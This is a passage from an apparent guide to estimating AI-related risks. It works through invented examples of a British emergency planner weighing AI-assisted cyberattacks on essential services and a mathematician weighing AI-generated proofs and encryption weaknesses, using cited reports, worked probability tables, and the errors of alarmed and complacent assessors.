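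The developer's engineer rarely warns about a safe agent, so her warning deserves more weight than one from the independent engineer. The same reasoning applies when an AI enthusiast admits to a danger or a campaigner against AI admits that a system is safe.

Often nobody has a record like this. The manager can then work out her estimate twice, once giving the engineer's opinion the weight she would give an independent expert's and once ignoring it. In the example, the estimates are 4% and 10%. If she would pay for further tests at either figure, she doesn't need to know how biased the engineer is. If her decision depends on which figure she uses, she should look for someone without the same interest before trying to guess the engineer's bias.

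The manager should apply the same standard to a developer, an investor, an academic whose field is under threat and a campaigner who raises money by warning about AI. If she can check an argument, she should not discount it because of who makes it. If the developer's engineer says the agent's account cannot delete files, the manager can log in to a test copy with the same permissions and try to delete one.

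## Two worries assessed from start to finish

An emergency planner in Britain fears that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cut people off from essential services within a year. A mathematician fears that AI proofs will leave her and her colleagues without a purpose. Both women are imaginary, and any figure marked "illustration" is their guess. All other figures are taken or calculated from published reports.

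### The claim about cyberattacks

The planner fills in the six entries before she reads any statistics, apart from the probability, which she adds at the end.

| Entry | Claim |
|---|---|
| **Who would suffer** | People in Britain who depend on hospitals, electricity, water or state benefits |
| **Causal path** | Attackers aim AI tools at an operator's systems, the tools find a way in, and the service stops |
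| **How badly** | At least 100,000 people go without the service itself for three days or more |
| **By when** | December 2027 |
| **How likely** | 17%, with a range from 4% to 62% (illustration) |
| **What would lower the estimate** | Investigators find that AI played little part in the worst recent attack |

She wrote the third entry with that attack in mind. In late November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British benefits and pensions, took its online services down after someone tried to break in. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reports that the website for universal credit, a benefit millions of people use, came back after six days, while pension services stayed offline. The department said payments continued as normal.

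The attack probably doesn't count as serious disruption by the planner's definition, because most people still got their money. If she had counted the loss of a website, her worry would already have come true. Some claimants reported missed or delayed payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), so the answer depends on how many were affected.

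It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the attack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that it was AI-enabled, citing "the speed and nature of the activity" (Bot Mutiny, *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says*, 2026). His office said only that these features suggested AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) lists what remained unknown, including whether an AI agent ran the intrusion or only helped the people who did. The speed is evidence of AI only if people using ordinary automated scripts would have been slower.

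### The planner's feelings and the substitution test

On the six-word scale that Petrova and colleagues developed, the planner rates herself 6 for anxious, 5 for afraid, 6 for worried, 2 for assured, 2 for hopeful and 1 for relieved. Her negative score is 5.7 and her positive score 1.7 (illustrative figures). She notes that some of her feeling comes from her father being unable to log in to his pension account, which is related to what she is judging, and some from having slept badly, which is unrelated to it.

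She also notes that the term "SI" may be affecting her. On December 5 the FBI warned of "SI-enabled campaigns" against critical infrastructure. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order directs US agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The term suggests something far more powerful than the cheap, freely available models that many attackers use, so she writes "AI" in her notes.

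For the substitution test, she imagines a foreign intelligence service that hires enough people to launch the same number of attacks with the same success rate. Her estimate should not change, since a power cut does the same harm to a hospital whoever causes it. If her estimate falls, the word "AI" had raised the original one. She should account for real differences between AI and hired hackers in the number of attacks or their success rate. AI tools search more thoroughly and cost less to run, which means more attacks, but they also produce a lot of detectable network activity, which helps defenders catch them.

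### How much of the rise is due to AI

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using frameworks that security testers had built to probe their own defences. These programs let a language model plan and carry out an intrusion. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

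Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief had warned of a coming "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks, but experts had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the number of flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*). The two statements may be consistent. Investigators could have recognized AI tools only after studying the autumn's incidents. Or attackers could have switched from ordinary tools to AI without attacking much more often, so AI-assisted attacks would rise while the total hardly changed.

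Japan's privacy regulator has published counts of unauthorized access. The September and annual figures come from Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

| Period | Reports of breaches | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| **Fiscal year 2025** | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| **September 2026** | 303 | 10.1 |
| **October 1–16, 2026** | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reported breaches rose about fivefold in a month. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com staff, 2026), so the rise probably doesn't reflect a new willingness to report. But news of breaches at other companies may have led many to search their own systems and find breaches that were months old.

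One attack can also appear many times in the regulator's figures. On November 13 attackers broke into KARTE, a service that other businesses use, and the data of about 2,200 companies leaked, as Jiji Press (2026) reports in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan*. If all of those companies filed reports, that attack would produce more than the 2,094 reports the regulator received between April 1 and October 16. Jiji Press also describes a private survey that found 237 breaches in all of November, less than a third of the number of reports the regulator received in half of October. The survey may have counted each attack once, or it may have missed many of them.

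The fivefold rise is therefore the growth in attacks, multiplied by the growth in reports per attack and the growth in the share of breaches that companies discover. Suppose, for illustration, that companies became 30% more likely to discover a breach. If reports per attack doubled, the number of attacks also roughly doubled, because 5.1 / (2 × 1.3) is about 2. If reports per attack quadrupled, the number of attacks didn't increase. The planner can't tell from the Japanese figures alone which happened, and even a real increase could have come from ordinary tools.

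A Reuters survey of 16 security companies narrows the possibilities. The companies put the increase in breaches at between 30% and 100% (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). Those estimates are far below the Japanese figures, even though the companies profit from alarm.

Direct evidence also shows that attackers use AI. According to an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, someone attacking a healthcare organization in Argentina gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). A separate count of exposed control panels for one attack framework, ARTEX, found 8,427 between June 1 and November 24. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after October 8, around the time of the surge in Japan.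 ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cautions that some of the panels belong to researchers.

The FBI's warning provides less evidence than its tone suggests. The bureau dates the campaigns to at least October and includes law enforcement among the targets, but it named no victims and gave no count. The warning is therefore good evidence that such attacks happen, but poor evidence of how often. ThreatRoundup also notes that people still choose the targets. From all the evidence, the planner concludes that AI explains a substantial part of the rise, though she can't say how much.

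### An estimate for the coming year

The planner still needs to estimate how many attacks disrupt services, since some only leak data such as a customer list. The NCSC's chief said that hostile states were behind 200 attacks on British critical infrastructure in the first five months of the year, and behind three-quarters of all such attacks over the past year (Computer Weekly, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*). These figures imply about 640 attacks a year from all sources.

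| | Basis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks a year before the rise** | Reported figures | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| **Increase due to AI** | Illustration, within the range the security companies gave | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| **Share of attacks that use AI** | Illustration | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| **AI-assisted attacks** | Arithmetic | 208 | 480 | 960 |
| **Share that cause serious disruption** | Illustration | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,000 |
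| **Chance of at least one** | Arithmetic | 4% | 17% | 62% |

The last row uses the same formula as the estimate for false police tips and likewise assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently. A flaw in software that every hospital uses would break that assumption.

In the middle column, 160 of the 480 AI-assisted attacks would have happened anyway with ordinary tools. Only the other 320 happened because of AI, and the chance that at least one of them causes serious disruption is 12%. The planner should quote 17% if asked how likely an AI-assisted disaster is, and 12% if asked how much risk AI has added.

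The row about serious disruption widens the range most, so it is the one to investigate first. Recent tests give some reason to lean towards the high column. On December 1 the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no planted flaw for them to find (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). The agency's reassurance that attackers exploit only known weaknesses describes what they did in the autumn and may not hold once they have models like these.

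She decides in advance how the DWP investigation's findings would change her estimate. If it finds that an AI agent ran the intrusion largely by itself, which she thinks is 20% likely, she will raise her estimate to 37%. Otherwise she will lower it to 12%. The figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 37% + 0.8 × 12% = 17% (illustration).

### The claim about mathematicians

The mathematician's worry is about meaning, so she has to separate it from unemployment and from danger.

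| Entry | Claim |
|---|---|
| **Who would suffer** | Research mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists |
| **Causal path** | AI finds the proofs, people are left to check and explain them, and they don't find that worth doing |
| **How badly** | They find their work pointless in most weeks for at least a year, although their jobs are secure |
| **By when** | The end of 2028 |
| **How likely** | 30% that the share who feel this way doubles, from 10% to 20% (illustration) |
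| **What would lower the estimate** | Yearly surveys show that people who work with AI proofs enjoy their work as much as before |

The first two steps are already happening. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, a problem open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Aaronson, who relayed this in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says such use of AI has become standard.

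Whether people find the remaining work worthwhile is a separate question. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams went beyond checking a proof by an Anthropic model and made it stronger and simpler. After an AI model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, Terence Tao wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, which suggests that the result interested him.

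But these people all have reputations already, unlike the morose graduate students in Aaronson's account. The pace of new results may also spoil the pleasure of explaining them. Aaronson writes that within days he had almost forgotten an AI-assisted result that would have been among the best of 2025. Someone who spends a month clarifying a proof may find that nobody is interested in it anymore.

Mathematicians also disagree about how much will be left to discover. The most famous open question in computer science, P versus NP, is whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Aaronson wrote in November that he could feel "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. Lance Fortnow, who works in the same field, expects never to see one "by man or machine". Neither has had the practice with feedback that would make such a hunch trustworthy, so the mathematician gives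 both hunches little weight.

No survey has measured how many mathematicians have lost their sense of purpose. The closest figure is Yang's correlation of −.24 between the perceived risk of replacement by AI and the meaning of work, which is for employees in general. If the first caused the second, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk would lower meaning by 0.24 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that would raise the share below the mathematician's threshold from 10% to about 15%. To reach 20%, perceived risk would have to rise by about 1.8 standard deviations. After a year like 2026, that seems possible but far from certain, so she settles on 30%.

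In this illustration, she rates herself 5 for anxious, 3 for afraid and 5 for worried, an average of 4.3, and 2 for assured, 4 for hopeful and 1 for relieved, an average of 2.3. None of the six words describes what bothers her most, so she borrows Hofstadter's "diminished" and gives it a 6.

In her substitution test, an institute of brilliant strangers publishes all the proofs instead of a machine. If she would feel just as useless, she is mourning the loss of her chance to be first, which is a status threat. If she would feel better, part of her distress comes from the fact that a machine did it. A change in her answer wouldn't reveal an error, as it would for the planner, because the harm she is estimating consists partly of how people feel about their work. She should still look for practical differences between the two cases. For example, the strangers might offer her a job, and they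 could explain their proofs in person.

### The security side of the same ability

Encryption depends on mathematical tasks that nobody knows how to do quickly. A proof of something mathematicians already believed may not affect encryption, but a system that can find such proofs might also find a fast way to do one of those tasks.

In a joint statement of December 5, 2026 on recent advances in cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI addressed weaknesses they had found and reported to the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

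Both companies have an interest in reassuring people, and the restrictions that keep the findings from attackers also keep outsiders from checking them. "No immediate threat" also doesn't rule out a threat next year. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside a few labs. According to Skinner, the head of the internet company Cloudflare has also warned that advances in AI could threaten existing encryption, though his company sells security and so he has an interest in raising alarm.

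The mathematician therefore writes a second claim, that by the end of 2027 attackers will use an AI-found weakness to read the private data of at least a million people. She estimates a 30% chance that someone outside the two companies finds a similar weakness. She puts the chance that it works against a system in real use at 10% if she trusts the companies' reassurance and 20% if she ignores it. If it works, she gives a 50% chance that attackers use it before anyone replaces the encryption. Multiplying these illustrative numbers gives 1.5% or 3%. Either figure would justify moving to stronger encryption soon, so she doesn't have to decide how far to trust the companies.

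Her discomfort helped her reach this assessment. She felt diminished because a machine had done something she thought required a trained mathematician, and that same ability is the first step toward breaking encryption. If she had dismissed the feeling as hurt pride, she might have dismissed the ability too. But the feeling and the hazard both come from that ability, so once she knows what the systems have proved, feeling diminished gives her no further evidence about encryption. A colleague who found the proofs thrilling has just as much reason to check whether encryption is at risk.

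### The report in four lines

Each worry gets the same four lines, and the mathematician's two claims have separate columns. The probabilities and ratings are all illustrations.

| | Cyberattacks on essential services | Mathematicians' purpose | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability and severity of harm** | 17% (4% to 62%) by December 2027; at least 100,000 people without a service for three days | 30% by the end of 2028; one mathematician in five finds the work pointless, up from one in ten | 1.5% to 3% by the end of 2027; attackers read the private data of a million people |
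| **Feelings noted** | Negative 5.7, positive 1.7; father's pension account offline; bad night's sleep | Negative 4.3, positive 2.3; diminished 6 | Same person and same feelings, with no weight in the estimate |
| **Values at stake** | Protection for people who can't manage without benefits; who should pay to repair old systems | Human understanding as something worth having for its own sake; credit for discoveries | Privacy; open research against secrecy |
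| **Remaining uncertainty** | How many attacks stop a service; what AI did in the DWP attack | No survey of mathematicians; whether the first shock fades | What the companies found, and whether others can find it |

A reader can disagree with one line and accept the rest. For example, someone who thinks mathematicians should be content to explain proofs disputes the third line, but that disagreement doesn't change the 30% figure.

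### How a careless assessor would go wrong

An alarmed assessor could become nearly certain that a cyberattack will cause serious disruption, using only real reports. He takes the fivefold rise in Japan as a fivefold rise in attacks and assumes that all of them use AI, which raises his count from 640 attacks to 3,264. At the planner's high figure of one serious disruption per 1,000 attacks, the probability of at least one is 96%. He also tells people that hackers have exposed the data of 260 million Japanese, about twice the country's population, without noticing that the total counts many people more than once.

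He might also add the outages that stopped American flights and disrupted banks in November. AI did play a part in them. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that banking and intelligence sources told Congress that organizations had overloaded their systems by rushing to install fixes for flaws AI had found. This is a different path to harm and should be a separate claim. It also needs a different remedy, because fear of attack makes people patch faster, which could cause more such outages.

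A complacent assessor can be just as selective. She reads that good practice could prevent nearly every attack, takes "nearly every" to mean 95%, and removes that share from the planner's 480. That leaves 24 attacks and a probability of 1%. But the agency was describing past attacks on organizations that had left known flaws open, some for years. The planner's success rate already reflects how badly organizations protect themselves, so the assessor would need evidence that they are about to improve to justify the reduction.

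In the mathematicians' case, the alarmed assessor fails to separate distress from evidence of hazard. He hears that students are in despair and that AI has found weaknesses in encryption, and he reports a 30% chance of catastrophe, although the 30% refers to people who find their work pointless. The complacent assessor notices that the people most upset by AI proofs are those who used to be best at proofs. She attributes all of the worry to vanity and dismisses the claim about encryption along with the rest.
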